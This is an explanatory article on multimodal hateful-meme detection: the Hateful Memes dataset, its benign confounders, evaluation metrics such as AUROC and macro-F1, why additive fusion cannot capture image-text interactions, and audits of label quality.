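# Detecting hateful memes with models that combine image and text

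## What a hateful meme is and how a detector is scored

A meme here is an image with text laid over it, made to be shared. Most memes are jokes, but some attack people for their race, religion or another such characteristic. Social platforms receive far more posts than human moderators can look at, so researchers have built software to find hateful memes. This is difficult because the image and the text can each be harmless while the combination is an attack. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a deliberately mild example, the sentence "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk. The sentence alone reads as a compliment and the picture alone just shows an animal, but together they make an insult.

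Kiela and colleagues at Facebook AI, the research group of the company that is now Meta, introduced the Hateful Memes dataset, which contains about 10,000 memes, each labeled hateful or not hateful. The dataset does not include the skunk meme, which they called "mean" and which would count as harmless under the definition behind their labels.

### What counts as hateful

The definition covers direct and indirect attacks on people because of their race, ethnicity, religion, caste, nationality, immigration status, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, disease or disability. An attack can be a claim that people are inferior, a call to exclude or segregate them, or violent or dehumanising speech, such as comparing them to animals. Mocking hate crimes also counts. The definition is close to the rules that Facebook applied to its users at the time.

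There are two notable exceptions. An insult to an individual, famous or not, is hate speech only if it attacks them for a protected characteristic. The skunk meme is not hateful because nothing in it ties "you" to any group. Attacking a group that perpetrates hate, such as a terrorist organisation, is also not hate speech, but a meme that equates the organisation with a whole race or ethnicity is hateful. So a detector needs information that is not in the meme, such as who the people in a photograph are and what they have done.

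The list does not include political opinion. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) re-annotated 2,030 of the memes and found that the original label largely misses political intolerance. A detector can therefore get a perfect score on this dataset and still fail to flag memes that many people would call hateful.

### From a meme to a verdict

*Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents each example as an image, the text laid over it, and a label that is 1 for hateful and 0 for benign. The detector receives the image and the text and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, that should be higher for memes more likely to be hateful. Someone then chooses a threshold, and the detector labels memes that score above it hateful and the rest benign. Training shapes the scores, but anyone can adjust the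 threshold afterwards without changing the model. Most of the puzzles about reported results discussed below arise because the scores and the threshold are set separately.

Optical character recognition (OCR) software finds text in an image and turns it into characters a program can process. The Hateful Memes dataset comes with the overlaid text already typed out, so researchers who use it can skip OCR, but a platform that receives only image files has to run it.

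An encoder is a neural network that turns an input into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that similar inputs get similar vectors. Image encoders do this for pictures and text encoders for sentences. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one of each and was trained to give a picture and its matching caption similar vectors. A detector that uses separate encoders also needs a fusion step, which combines the information extracted from the image and the text. In the simplest version, the detector scores the picture and the words separately and averages the two scores.

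A vision-language model (VLM) takes both images and text as input. Large VLMs are built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and answer in words. Herrmann and colleagues describe how such a model converts the image into visual tokens, units that can be placed in the same sequence as pieces of text, and how the language model then processes the whole sequence at once.

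An existing model can be applied to memes in two ways, fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled memes, which changes its weights. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged. Herrmann and colleagues show the model a meme, ask whether the content is "Hateful" or "Neutral", and use the answer as the classification. Prompting is called zero-shot if the prompt contains no labelled examples and few-shot if it contains a handful.

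### Accuracy, macro-F1 and AUROC on five memes

Suppose a test set has five memes. A detector gives the two hateful memes scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the three harmless ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags the memes scored 0.9 and 0.6. It catches one hateful meme, misses the other, raises one false alarm and correctly passes two harmless memes. Three of its five verdicts are right, so its accuracy is 0.60. This is better than the 0.50 expected from a coin flip, but a program that calls every meme harmless without looking at any of them would also get 0.60 here.

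Macro-F1 separates the two. The F1 score of a class combines precision (of the memes given this label, how many deserved it) with recall (of the memes that deserved the label, how many got it):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the memes correctly given the label, $FP$ those wrongly given it and $FN$ those that should have had it and did not. For the hateful class this is 2/4, or 0.50. For the harmless class it is 4/6, or 0.67. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.58; the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, calls it the unweighted mean, because a class counts the same however few examples it has. The program that calls everything harmless gets 0.75 on the harmless class and 0 on the hateful one, so its macro-F1 is only 0.38.

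AUROC needs no threshold at all. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful meme gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{number of hateful–harmless pairs in the right order}}{\text{number of hateful–harmless pairs}}$$

Suppose a detector gives two hateful memes scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a hateful meme with a harmless one, and the hateful meme scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6. AUROC is the fraction of pairs in the right order, which here is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Papers on memes usually multiply AUROC by 100, so they would report 83.

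The name, area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, comes from another way to compute the same number. The curve plots the share of hateful memes flagged (the true positive rate) against the share of harmless memes flagged (the false positive rate) as the threshold falls from above every score to below every score. In the toy case, the curve rises to a true positive rate of 0.5 when the threshold passes 0.9, moves right to a false positive rate of 1/3 at 0.6, rises to a true positive rate of 1 at 0.4, and moves right to the end as the last two harmless memes are flagged. The area under it is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1, which is 5/6 again.

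| Threshold | Scores flagged as hateful | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | none | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 0.35 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Each row shows the same detector at a different threshold, and 0.5 is a poor choice. Thresholds of 0.7 and 0.35 give the same accuracy, but at 0.7 the detector misses a hateful meme, while at 0.35 it flags a harmless one. Which threshold is preferable depends on which mistake is worse. *Classification*, a page in Google's machine-learning course, advises a threshold with fewer false alarms when those are the worse mistake, and one with fewer misses when misses are.

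### High AUROC, poor accuracy

Since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can be high even when accuracy at the usual threshold of 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose half the memes in a test set are hateful, and a detector scores all the hateful ones between 0.3 and 0.4 and all the harmless ones below 0.2. Its AUROC is 1, the maximum, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flags nothing and its accuracy is 50%. At a threshold of 0.25 it classifies every meme correctly.

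One detector can have a higher AUROC than another but a lower accuracy, as happened in the competition that Facebook AI ran on its dataset in 2020. Entrants submitted a score for every meme in a test set, and prizes were awarded by AUROC. According to the official competition report, *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2021), the second-placed entry had an AUROC of 0.831 and an accuracy of 0.695, and the third-placed entry had an AUROC of 0.811 and an accuracy of 0.765. The second-placed entry was slightly more reliable at scoring hateful memes above harmless ones, but it misclassified about 140 more of the 2,000 test memes.

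The two teams' accounts partly explain this. In *Vilio*, the runner-up, Muennighoff (2020), points out that AUROC ignores whether the scores are high or low, and says that the system was optimised for ranking. It blended many models, in part by rank averaging, which keeps each meme's position in a model's ordering but discards the size of its score. A blended score above 0.5 therefore need not mean that a meme is more likely hateful than not.

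The third-placed team, Velioglu and Rose (2020), classified each meme before giving it a score. In *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches*, 27 models vote on each meme. If the majority votes hateful, the meme gets the highest score that any of the 27 gave it, and if the majority votes harmless, it gets the lowest. A threshold of 0.5 then reproduces the vote exactly, which should help accuracy. The published AUROC and accuracy figures don't show how much of the seven-point gap a better threshold would have closed for Muennighoff, because two detectors with nearly equal AUROC can also differ in where along the ranking their mistakes fall.

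Muennighoff's paper gives different figures, an AUROC of 82.5 and an accuracy of 75.4%, apparently from the earlier test set of 1,000 memes and not from the 2,000 that decided the prizes. It lists human annotators at an AUROC of 82.7 and an accuracy of 84.7%, so the system nearly matched people by AUROC but was about nine points behind by accuracy. Muennighoff's explanation, which seems right, is that people are better at giving a yes or no answer than at assigning a probability. A claim of "human-level" detection therefore depends heavily on the measure used.

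### Which measure a paper reports

Kiela and colleagues recommended AUROC as the main measure on their dataset. They also recommended reporting accuracy, because it is easier to interpret and half of their test set was hateful. Most later work on the dataset follows them. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) lists AUROC, accuracy and macro-F1 as the most common measures, while *AHA-Memes* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic memes, uses macro-F1 as its main measure. An accuracy of 76 and an AUROC of 76 mean different things, so one paper's accuracy should not be compared with another's AUROC.

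Some models answer in words instead of giving a score. Researchers with access to such a model's token probabilities can use the probability it assigns to "hateful" as the next token as its score. In a zero-shot test on the Hateful Memes dataset, Mei and colleagues report an AUROC of 71.9 and an accuracy of 63.2% for Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model that anyone can run. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is available only through the company's service, they list an accuracy of 65.0% and no AUROC. A yes-or-no answer alone gives only one point on the ROC curve, so a moderator has no threshold to adjust.

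The meaning of "F1" in a table also needs checking, since some papers report the F1 of the hateful class alone. On Harm-P, another meme dataset, Mei and colleagues give GPT-4o an accuracy of 52.4 and an F1 of 5.6. That cannot be a macro-F1, which is never below about 34 at that accuracy. If it is the F1 of the harmful class, it fits a model that labeled almost every meme harmless, whereas the accuracy alone would have looked like guessing.

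## Why neither the image nor the text is enough

The insult in the skunk meme comes from the combination of words and picture, so a program that receives only one of them cannot detect it. Other hateful memes can be recognized from the text alone. How well a detector works with only the text or only the image depends on the proportion of each kind among the memes it is given.

### How pictures and words combine

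A picture of a skunk turns the caption "love the way you smell today" from praise into sarcasm. Kiela and colleagues give a second mild example that works the same way, the caption "look how many people love you" over a picture of a tumbleweed, which suggests a deserted place.

In other memes, the text contains the insult and the picture shows its target. For example, a caption might say that "they" should never have been let in, without identifying who "they" are. Over a photo of raccoons in a kitchen, the caption is a joke about pests, but over a photo of people in recognisable religious dress, it is a call to exclude them.

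An image and its text can also make a comparison together that neither makes alone. Kiela and colleagues mention memes that equate women with "dishwashers", a word that is ordinary next to a kitchen appliance but becomes an attack next to a photo of a woman. In their data, "dishwasher" was among the ten most frequent words in memes that are hateful only when image and text are combined. It was also in the top ten for harmless memes that annotators had made from hateful ones by swapping the picture, so the word alone is a weak clue to the label. Comparisons were common among the attacks in the development set, the part of the data reserved for tuning, where 17.2% compared people to criminals, 9.2% to objects and 4.0% to animals.

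Some memes are hateful because of their text alone. If the text declares a religious group inferior, the meme is hateful whatever the image shows, and an ordinary text classifier has a fair chance of catching it. Kiela and colleagues use the term unimodal hate for memes that are hateful because of the text or the image alone, and almost all the cases they found were in the text. The language in these memes was stronger and more often aimed at religious groups. The team would have found more of them if it had not first removed every meme containing a slur, on the grounds that a slur is hateful without any picture.

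Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024), in *Text or Image?*, suggest that images in hateful memes mostly act as "facilitators" that give the words context. That fits the memes that picture a target better than it fits the skunk meme, where the meaning comes mostly from the picture.

### Benign confounders

To stop models from relying on the image or the text alone, Kiela and colleagues added benign confounders to their dataset, which are copies of hateful memes with the image or the text changed just enough to make them harmless. An image confounder replaces only the picture, and a text confounder replaces only the text. If the skunk meme counted as hateful, "love the way you smell today" over a picture of roses would be its image confounder, and the skunk with the sentence "skunks have a very particular smell" would be its text confounder.

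Without image confounders, a model can score well by relying on shortcuts. Kiela and colleagues worried, for example, that words like "black" and "white" might be strongly correlated with hate speech in the data, so a model could flag those words and ignore everything else. An image confounder pairs the same words with a different image and has the opposite label, so a model that looks only at the words will misclassify one of the two memes.

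Looking for confounders also helped the team sort the memes. If annotators could find no replacement text that made a meme harmless, the image was hateful by itself. If they could find no replacement image that made it harmless, the text was probably hateful by itself. This second inference is weaker because the annotators may have missed a suitable image.

### What a triplet rules out

A hateful meme together with one confounder of each kind makes a triplet:

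| Text | Image | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "love the way you smell today" | skunk | hateful |
| "love the way you smell today" | roses | harmless |
| "skunks have a very particular smell" | skunk | harmless |

(The label "hateful" stands in here for "mean", as it will in the rest of the examples.)

A model that receives only the text must give the first two memes the same score because their text is identical, so it gets one of them wrong at any threshold. Even if it gets the third right, its accuracy is at most 2/3. An image-only model has the same problem with the first and third memes, and the same limit. Always answering "harmless" also gives 2/3, so no unimodal model can beat that baseline on triplets.

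The limit on a text-only model's AUROC is a little higher, at 0.75. Each triplet contains two pairs of a hateful and a harmless meme. The model ties on one pair, which counts as half, and can order the other correctly, so its AUROC is at most (0.5 + 1)/2. The limit is the same for any number of triplets, because the model gives the hateful memes and their image confounders the same list of scores. A random score from one list beats a random score from the other half the time, with ties counted as half. Only the comparisons with text confounders can do better than that.

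The real test set is easier than one made only of triplets. Kiela and colleagues made it 40% multimodal hate, 10% unimodal hate, 20% text confounders, 20% image confounders and 10% unrelated harmless memes. If every confounder is in the same test set as the hateful meme it came from, and no two image confounders come from the same meme, then in every 100 memes, 20 image confounders share their text with 20 hateful memes. A text-only model must make at least 20 mistakes, so its accuracy is at most 80%. AUROC compares 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of one hateful and one harmless meme. The model can do no better than chance on 20 × 20 = 400 of them, which is equivalent to getting 200 wrong, so its AUROC is at most 0.92. The same calculation applies to an image-only model.

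So a text-only model could score an AUROC above 0.75 on this dataset. The 0.92 limit is very generous, since it assumes that the model gives the right answer whenever the text is compatible with only one label.

### What a triplet does not rule out

Kiela and colleagues write that, because of confounders, any system that solves the task "has to be multimodal". This is right in the sense that the system needs both inputs. A triplet does not require the system to work out what the words mean in light of the picture, though the phrase is easily read as making that stronger claim.

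Suppose a model scores the text and the image separately and adds the two scores. It gives 1 to "love the way you smell today", 1 to the image of the skunk, and 0 to both the image of the roses and the sentence about skunks. The hateful meme then gets 2, and each confounder gets 1. With a threshold of 1.5, the model classifies all three correctly, and its AUROC is 1.

This model cannot account for how the skunk changes the meaning of the compliment. The picture and the compliment each add a fixed amount to the meme's hatefulness score, whatever they are paired with. Exposing this failure requires test memes in which the same picture is hateful with one sentence and harmless with another, and in which the same sentence is hateful or harmless depending on the picture.

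Two examples from Kiela and colleagues show that whether a meme is insulting can depend on the combination of image and text. A picture of a skunk with the text "love the way you smell today" is mean, and so is a picture of a tumbleweed with "look how many people love you". If we swap the texts, the memes are odd but not insulting.

| | Skunk | Tumbleweed |
|---|---|---|
| "love the way you smell today" | mean | harmless |
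| "look how many people love you" | harmless | mean |

Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the scores of the smell sentence and the love sentence, let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the scores of the skunk and the tumbleweed, and let $c$ be the threshold. To get all four memes right, the adding model needs

$$
\begin{aligned}
a_1 + b_1 &> c \\
a_2 + b_2 &> c \\
a_1 + b_2 &\le c \\
a_2 + b_1 &\le c
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the two top lines gives $a_1 + a_2 + b_1 + b_2 > 2c$. Adding the two bottom lines gives $a_1 + a_2 + b_1 + b_2 \le 2c$. These inequalities cannot both be true, so no choice of scores and threshold works. Better encoders or more training data would not help, because the contradiction holds however the four scores are produced.

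The model can still get three of the four memes right, for example by flagging only the skunk with the smell sentence. But its AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever scores it uses. The scores of the two mean memes always add up to the same total as those of the two harmless ones, so if one mean meme scores above a harmless one, the other mean meme scores below the other harmless one, and the two comparisons cancel out.

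The tumbleweed meme gives a more natural set of four combinations than the swapped memes, which may look contrived. "Look how many people love you" is mean over a tumbleweed and kind over a cheering crowd. Kiela and colleagues' text confounder, "look how many people hate you", is reassuring over a tumbleweed and would be mean over a crowd. Changing the picture reverses the meaning of each sentence, and a fixed score for the tumbleweed can't represent that.

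Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, consider the smallest case, where the text carries one yes-or-no fact and the image carries another. There are 16 possible rules for turning the two facts into a yes-or-no label, and adding a text score to an image score can reproduce 14 of them. The two exceptions are "exactly one of the facts is true" and its opposite, "both or neither", which is the pattern in the square. A triplet follows the rule "hateful only if both parts are the suspicious ones", which adding the scores can reproduce.

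Hessel and Lee sampled more than 5 million random logical rules over three facts in the text and three in the image, and found none that an adding model could reproduce perfectly. Real memes depend on far more than one fact in each, so an adding model's ability to solve a meme and its two confounders is no reason to expect that addition is enough for hateful memes generally. But because it can solve them, a correct answer on all three is weak evidence that a model does more than add.

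### Late and early fusion

Adding or averaging separate scores is a form of late fusion, which combines the image and text only at the end. Kiela and colleagues' late-fusion baseline averages the output scores of ResNet-152, an image network, and BERT, a language model. The mean is half the sum, so the proof above applies to this baseline.

Joining the encoders' vectors before making a decision does not always help. If the program puts the image and text vectors end to end and applies a single linear layer, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, the total is still a text part plus an image part. Hessel and Lee use this model as their standard example of an additive one. Kiela and colleagues' "Concat BERT" also puts the vectors end to end, but it then applies a small neural network with more than one layer, which can in principle compute more than a sum of the two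 parts.

An additive model has no term that depends on both inputs at once. *Foundations and Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, writes additive fusion as $w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the features of the two inputs and the $w$'s are learned weights. It writes multiplicative fusion as the same formula plus a cross term, $w_3(x_1 \times x_2)$. One cross term is enough to separate the mean memes from the harmless ones among the four skunk and tumbleweed memes. Let $x_1$ be 1 for the smell sentence and −1 for the love sentence, and let $x_2$ be 1 for the skunk and −1 for the tumbleweed. The product is 1 for both mean memes and −1 for both harmless ones.

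Early fusion lets the image and text affect each other's processing from an early stage. The early-fusion baselines in the 2020 paper are transformers, networks in which the representation of each element of the input can depend on all the others. VisualBERT, for example, takes in the meme's words together with vectors for regions of the picture that an object detector has picked out. The vector for "smell" can therefore be different when one of the regions contains a skunk. This means the model can solve the square, but training may not make use of that ability.

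### The 2020 baselines

Kiela and colleagues trained these models on their dataset and tested them on its original test set of 1,000 memes, now called the seen test set. Each figure except the one for people is an average over three training runs.

| Model | Input and fusion | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-Grid | image only (ResNet-152) | 52.7 | 53.7 |
| Image-Region | image only (object detector) | 52.4 | 57.7 |
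| Text BERT | text only | 62.8 | 69.0 |
| Late Fusion | mean of ResNet-152 and BERT scores | 63.2 | 69.3 |
| Concat BERT | joined vectors, then a small network | 61.5 | 67.8 |
| MMBT-Grid | early fusion, ResNet-152 features | 62.8 | 69.5 |
| MMBT-Region | early fusion, object-detector features | 67.7 | 73.8 |
| VisualBERT | early fusion, object-detector features | 66.7 | 74.4 |
| VisualBERT COCO | the same, pretrained on captioned photos | 69.5 | 75.4 |
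| People | both | 84.7 | – |

The image-only models are barely better than guessing. The text-only model is clearly better, partly because nearly all the unimodal hate is in the text, but it is far below the AUROC of 0.92 that the make-up of the test set would allow. In 2020, the simplest way of combining the two, late fusion, which adds the image score to the text score, gained 0.3 points of AUROC, about the size of the variation between training runs. An earlier version of the paper gives lower figures throughout, with late fusion slightly below text alone, at 64.8 against 65.1.

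The best early-fusion model scores about six points above late fusion. Kiela and colleagues conclude that models perform better with more advanced fusion, but their own table makes comparisons of this kind look unreliable.

MMBT-Grid, an early-fusion model, scored 69.5, while the late-fusion baseline with the same two encoders scored 69.3. Replacing MMBT-Grid's ResNet-152 features with features from the object detector, with the fusion unchanged, raised the score to 73.8. Judging by these figures, most of the gain comes from the better description of the picture, perhaps because early fusion helps only when there is something useful to fuse.

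The strongest baselines score similarly on the other test set, the 2,000 unseen memes of the 2020 competition. Burbi, Baldrati and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping Memes to Words for Multimodal Hateful Meme Classification*, list VisualBERT COCO at an AUROC of 74.6 and ViLBERT CC, another early-fusion model pretrained on captioned images, at 72.8. On the seen set the models scored 75.4 and 74.5.

### When the image encoder can read

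Newer figures seem at first to contradict this. On the unseen test set, Burbi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 81.4 for a classifier that used only CLIP's image encoder, several points above the early-fusion models of 2020. A classifier that used only the text encoder got 63.4, and adding the two got 82.9. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* reports a similar gap, with 79.6 for the image encoder and 63.0 for the text encoder.

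A meme's text is part of its image. A hateful meme and its text confounder show the same skunk with different words, so an image encoder that can read the words isn't using the picture alone. The triplet limit for image-only models therefore holds only if the model receives the picture without the words or can't read them.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, gives direct evidence that the model can read words in images. OpenAI's researchers turned sentences from film reviews into images and trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image features to tell positive sentences from negative ones. It was right 80.5% of the time, about as good as a simple classifier given the sentences as text. On the development set of the Hateful Memes dataset, the same kind of classifier reached an AUROC of 77.3 without being given the text separately,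 while the best of 56 other image models reached 58.6. Some of this difference may exist because CLIP is better at recognising what is in the pictures. A cleaner test would erase the words from the images and run the classifier again. Kiela and colleagues' meme-making tool saved a copy of each meme in a format that allows this.

Burbi and colleagues also tested the two encoders on HarMeme, a collection of real memes about COVID-19 from social networks, which has no constructed confounders. The text encoder alone had an AUROC of 87.0 on HarMeme, against 63.4 on the Hateful Memes dataset. HarMeme's labels mark harm, not hate, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that text alone works much better on memes people post online. The low text-only score on the Hateful Memes dataset is due partly to the deliberate choice of test memes and partly to the nature of memes.

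### Measuring interaction with EMAP

A model that can use interactions between image and text may not do so. Hessel and Lee's method for checking a trained model directly, empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP), replaces the model's scores with the closest ones that could come from adding separate image and text scores, then measures how much performance drops.

It starts with a test set of $N$ memes, each with a text $t_i$ and an image $v_i$. The researcher runs the model $f$ on every text with every image, including the combinations that don't occur in the data, which makes $N^2$ scores. The new score for meme $i$ is then the average score of its text over all images, plus the average score of its image over all texts, minus the average of everything:

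$$\hat f(t_i, v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_i, v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_j, v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j, v_k)$$

The first term depends only on the text and the second only on the image, so any effect of their particular combination on the model's score is removed. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive function has a lower squared error against the original scores over all $N^2$ combinations.

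A perfect model on the skunk and tumbleweed square gives 1 to the mean memes and 0 to the harmless ones. Its scores average 0.5 for each sentence, 0.5 for each image, and 0.5 overall. Adding the sentence and image averages and subtracting the overall average gives every meme 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so AUROC falls from 1 to 0.5.

The result is different on the triplet for a perfect model that also gives 0 to the unused combination, roses with the sentence about skunks. The hateful meme's text and image each average 2/3, and the overall average is 4/9, so its new score is 8/9. Both confounders get 2/9. The hateful meme still ranks first and AUROC is still 1, so EMAP correctly shows that the triplet can be ranked without an interaction between image and text.

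Hessel and Lee checked the method on tasks that do need one. On artificial data whose labels depend on the product of the two inputs, a neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8%, where guessing gives 50%. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about pictures balanced so that the question alone would not reveal the answer, the accuracy of a transformer called LXMERT fell from 70.3% to 40.5%.

They then tested seven tasks on ordinary social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture or predicting which of two Reddit posts would be more popular. On six of them, EMAP made practically no difference. In one of the sentiment tasks, a model capable of interactions had an accuracy of 80.9%, against 76.1% for a linear model that could only add the contributions of the text and the image. After EMAP removed the interactions, the stronger model's accuracy was still 80.7%, so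 it was better mainly because it used the text and the image better separately, although its lead would usually be attributed to the interactions.

This is a reason to be careful with the 2020 baselines. VisualBERT's lead over late fusion could come from interactions between image and text or from better use of the image and the text separately, and the AUROC figures do not distinguish the two. Hessel and Lee did not run EMAP on the Hateful Memes dataset. They recommend that researchers report their best model's EMAP score alongside the scores of text-only, image-only and additive models.

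EMAP describes one trained model on one dataset. If that model doesn't use interactions, it may have failed to learn something the task requires. Hessel and Lee suggest that interactions may take much more training data to learn, or that the encoders may be too weak to supply the details that interactions depend on. The number of model runs also grows with the square of the test set's size, so the 1,000 seen memes require a million runs. For large datasets, Hessel and Lee repeat the calculation on random samples of about 500 examples.

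EMAP assumes that the text and the image are separate inputs, but a meme's words are also printed on its picture. When EMAP pairs the image with another meme's text, the original words stay in the image, where an encoder like CLIP's can interpret them together with the picture. The image's average score then includes this interaction, and EMAP counts it as a contribution of the image alone. A model could therefore combine the two well inside its image encoder and perform just as well under EMAP. To get a meaningful answer, a researcher would have to remove the overlaid text from the images first.

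## Choosing a definition and labelled memes

A detector learns what "hateful" means from the labels on its training memes, and researchers score it by how often it matches the labels on a test set. What a score means therefore depends largely on the definition, the memes chosen and the annotators hired. Kiela and colleagues documented these decisions step by step for the Hateful Memes dataset.

### How Facebook AI built its dataset

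The team began with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. It removed duplicates and images that were not memes, which left 162,000. Annotators from an outside company then kept only memes in English and removed those that broke other common platform rules, such as rules against nudity or calls to violence. Removing memes with slurs left about 46,000 candidates.

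Nobody knew who had made the original memes, so the team could not get permission to release them and rebuilt them instead. Annotators searched the Getty Images stock library for a picture that kept the meaning of the original, and dropped the meme if they found none. They then laid the original words over the new picture with a custom tool. This gave the team images it could license to researchers and an exact record of each meme's text. It also removed clues such as the look of a particular meme-making website, which a model might have learned to associate with hate. But the rebuilt memes are tidier than the ones people post, which users have often cropped, copied and compressed many times.

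Different annotators rated each rebuilt meme as definitely hateful, definitely not hateful, or "not sure". The paper gives the number of ratings per meme as three in one sentence and five in the next. If the ratings mostly agreed, the majority decided the label. If they disagreed strongly, experts decided, and if the experts also disagreed, the team discarded the meme. Annotators then looked for benign confounders for the hateful memes. After a final round of filtering, 10,000 memes remained. Each had taken an average of 27 minutes, or about 4,500 hours in total.

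Because this filtering removed memes with slurs or calls to violence, a high score on the dataset is no evidence that a detector catches them. It also removed memes the experts disagreed on, which a platform still has to decide how to handle.

### Training and test sets

The table below lists the parts of the dataset, including the competition's unseen test set. It draws on the original paper and Kiela and colleagues' report on the competition.

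| Part | Memes | Hateful | Make-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 8,500 | 3,019 (36%) | mostly harmless memes and unimodal hate |
| Development | 500 | about half | planned as for the seen test set |
| Seen test | 1,000 | 490 (49%) | planned as 50% hate, mostly multimodal, 40% confounders and 10% other harmless memes |
| Unseen test | 2,000 | 750 (38%) | no unimodal hate |

Many of the hateful memes in the training set are hateful in their text alone, so a detector can do quite well there by reading only the words. The unseen test set has no such memes. The share of hateful memes also varies between sets, so a program that calls everything harmless gets 51% accuracy on the seen test set and 62.5% on the unseen one. The competition's runner-up got 69.5% on the unseen set, only seven points better than that program.

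Papers give the dataset's size as 10,000 or 12,000 depending on whether they include the competition's additions. *Detecting Offensive Memes with Social Biases in Singapore Context* (2025) merged all the files and got 12,540 entries, 400 of them duplicates. Anyone who combines the files should remove the duplicates, or the same meme may end up in both the training and evaluation data.

The labels have also changed, because the organisers had memes re-annotated during the competition. This probably explains why Mei and colleagues count slightly more hateful memes than appear in the table, with 3,050 in the training set and exactly 500 in the seen test set. The totals differ by only a few dozen, but more labels than that may have changed, since a meme relabelled as hateful cancels out one relabelled as harmless.

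The confounders also made it possible to identify hateful memes without interpreting them. In the skunk triplet, only the hateful meme has both the repeated sentence and the repeated picture, so an entrant with the whole test set could find it by matching texts and pictures. Kiela and colleagues acknowledged in the competition report that entrants could infer one label from others in this way. This method does not work on a platform, where memes do not arrive with their confounders. A score on this dataset is therefore fair only if the system judges each test meme without looking at the rest.

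### How far people agree with the labels

Kiela and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of memes on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The team multiplied kappa by 100 and reported 68.4, which it called "moderate". If there had been only two ratings and each rater had called half the memes hateful, $p_e$ would be 0.5, and a kappa of 0.684 would mean that the raters agreed on 84% of the memes. This conversion is rough because raters could also choose "not sure".

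The team then asked a different group of trained annotators to label the seen test set. They matched the final labels 84.7% of the time, and between 83% and 87% of the time in each of ten batches. On a test set that is half hateful, this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.69, so they agreed with the final labels about as well as the original raters agreed with each other.

Later papers compare their models with a "human" figure of 84.7%, which measures how well trained people without expert knowledge reproduce labels that experts had checked. A model that scores higher has matched those labels better than people did, possibly by learning the annotators' habits from thousands of examples, but it may still be worse at understanding memes.

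### Wrong labels or honest disagreement

Some researchers have concluded that many of the labels are wrong. *Disentangling Hate in Online Memes* (2021) examined the memes that its new detector misclassified and found one labelled harmless that seemed to demean Catholics. It also found similar memes with opposite labels. These are a few examples from one error analysis, so they do not show how common the problem is.

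*VModA* (2025), a paper on a moderation system built from prompted vision-language models, contains a larger audit. The researchers ran the system with four different models on all 2,000 unseen test memes. For 489 memes, at least three of the four models contradicted the official label. Human annotators reviewed these memes and judged 356 of the labels wrong, which is 17.8% of the test set. If the annotators were right, a perfect detector would be only about 82% accurate on the official labels.

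That figure is open to doubt. The annotators reviewed only memes whose labels differed from the models' predictions, and seeing only disputed labels may have made them readier to overturn one. The audit had no comparison group of memes whose labels matched the predictions, so it does not show how often the same annotators would reject those labels. Trained annotators disagreed with about 15% of the labels in the seen test set, so a rejection rate of 17.8% could be mostly ordinary disagreement. On the other hand, the annotators might have found further errors among the memes they did not review.

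The same audit covered HarMeme, a collection of COVID-19 memes. The models' answers differed from 683 of its 3,544 labels, and the audit's annotators judged 525 of those labels wrong. But the models had been told to apply Facebook's definition of hate speech, while HarMeme's labels mark harm, so some of the disputed labels may be correct under the definition that HarMeme's own annotators used. The publishers of the audited datasets confirmed some of the problems the researchers reported, and blamed noisy keyword searches and standards that had changed since the data was collected.

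### Five other datasets

Papers on meme detection often report scores on several datasets, and "hateful" means different things across them. The table describes five datasets that Mei and colleagues used alongside the Hateful Memes dataset. The sizes are for training and test memes.

| Dataset | Subject and source | A positive label means | Training + test | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAMI | women; Twitter, Reddit, meme sites and anti-women forums | misogynistic | 10,000 + 1,000 | 50% |
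| HarMeme | COVID-19 and related politics; Google and social media | very or partially harmful | 3,013 + 354 | 35% |
| Harm-P | US politics; companion to HarMeme | very or partially harmful | 3,020 + 355 | 49% |
| MultiOFF | Reddit, Facebook, Twitter and Instagram | offensive | 445 + 149 | 41% |
| PrideMM | LGBTQ+ themes | hate speech | 5,063 + 507 | 49% |

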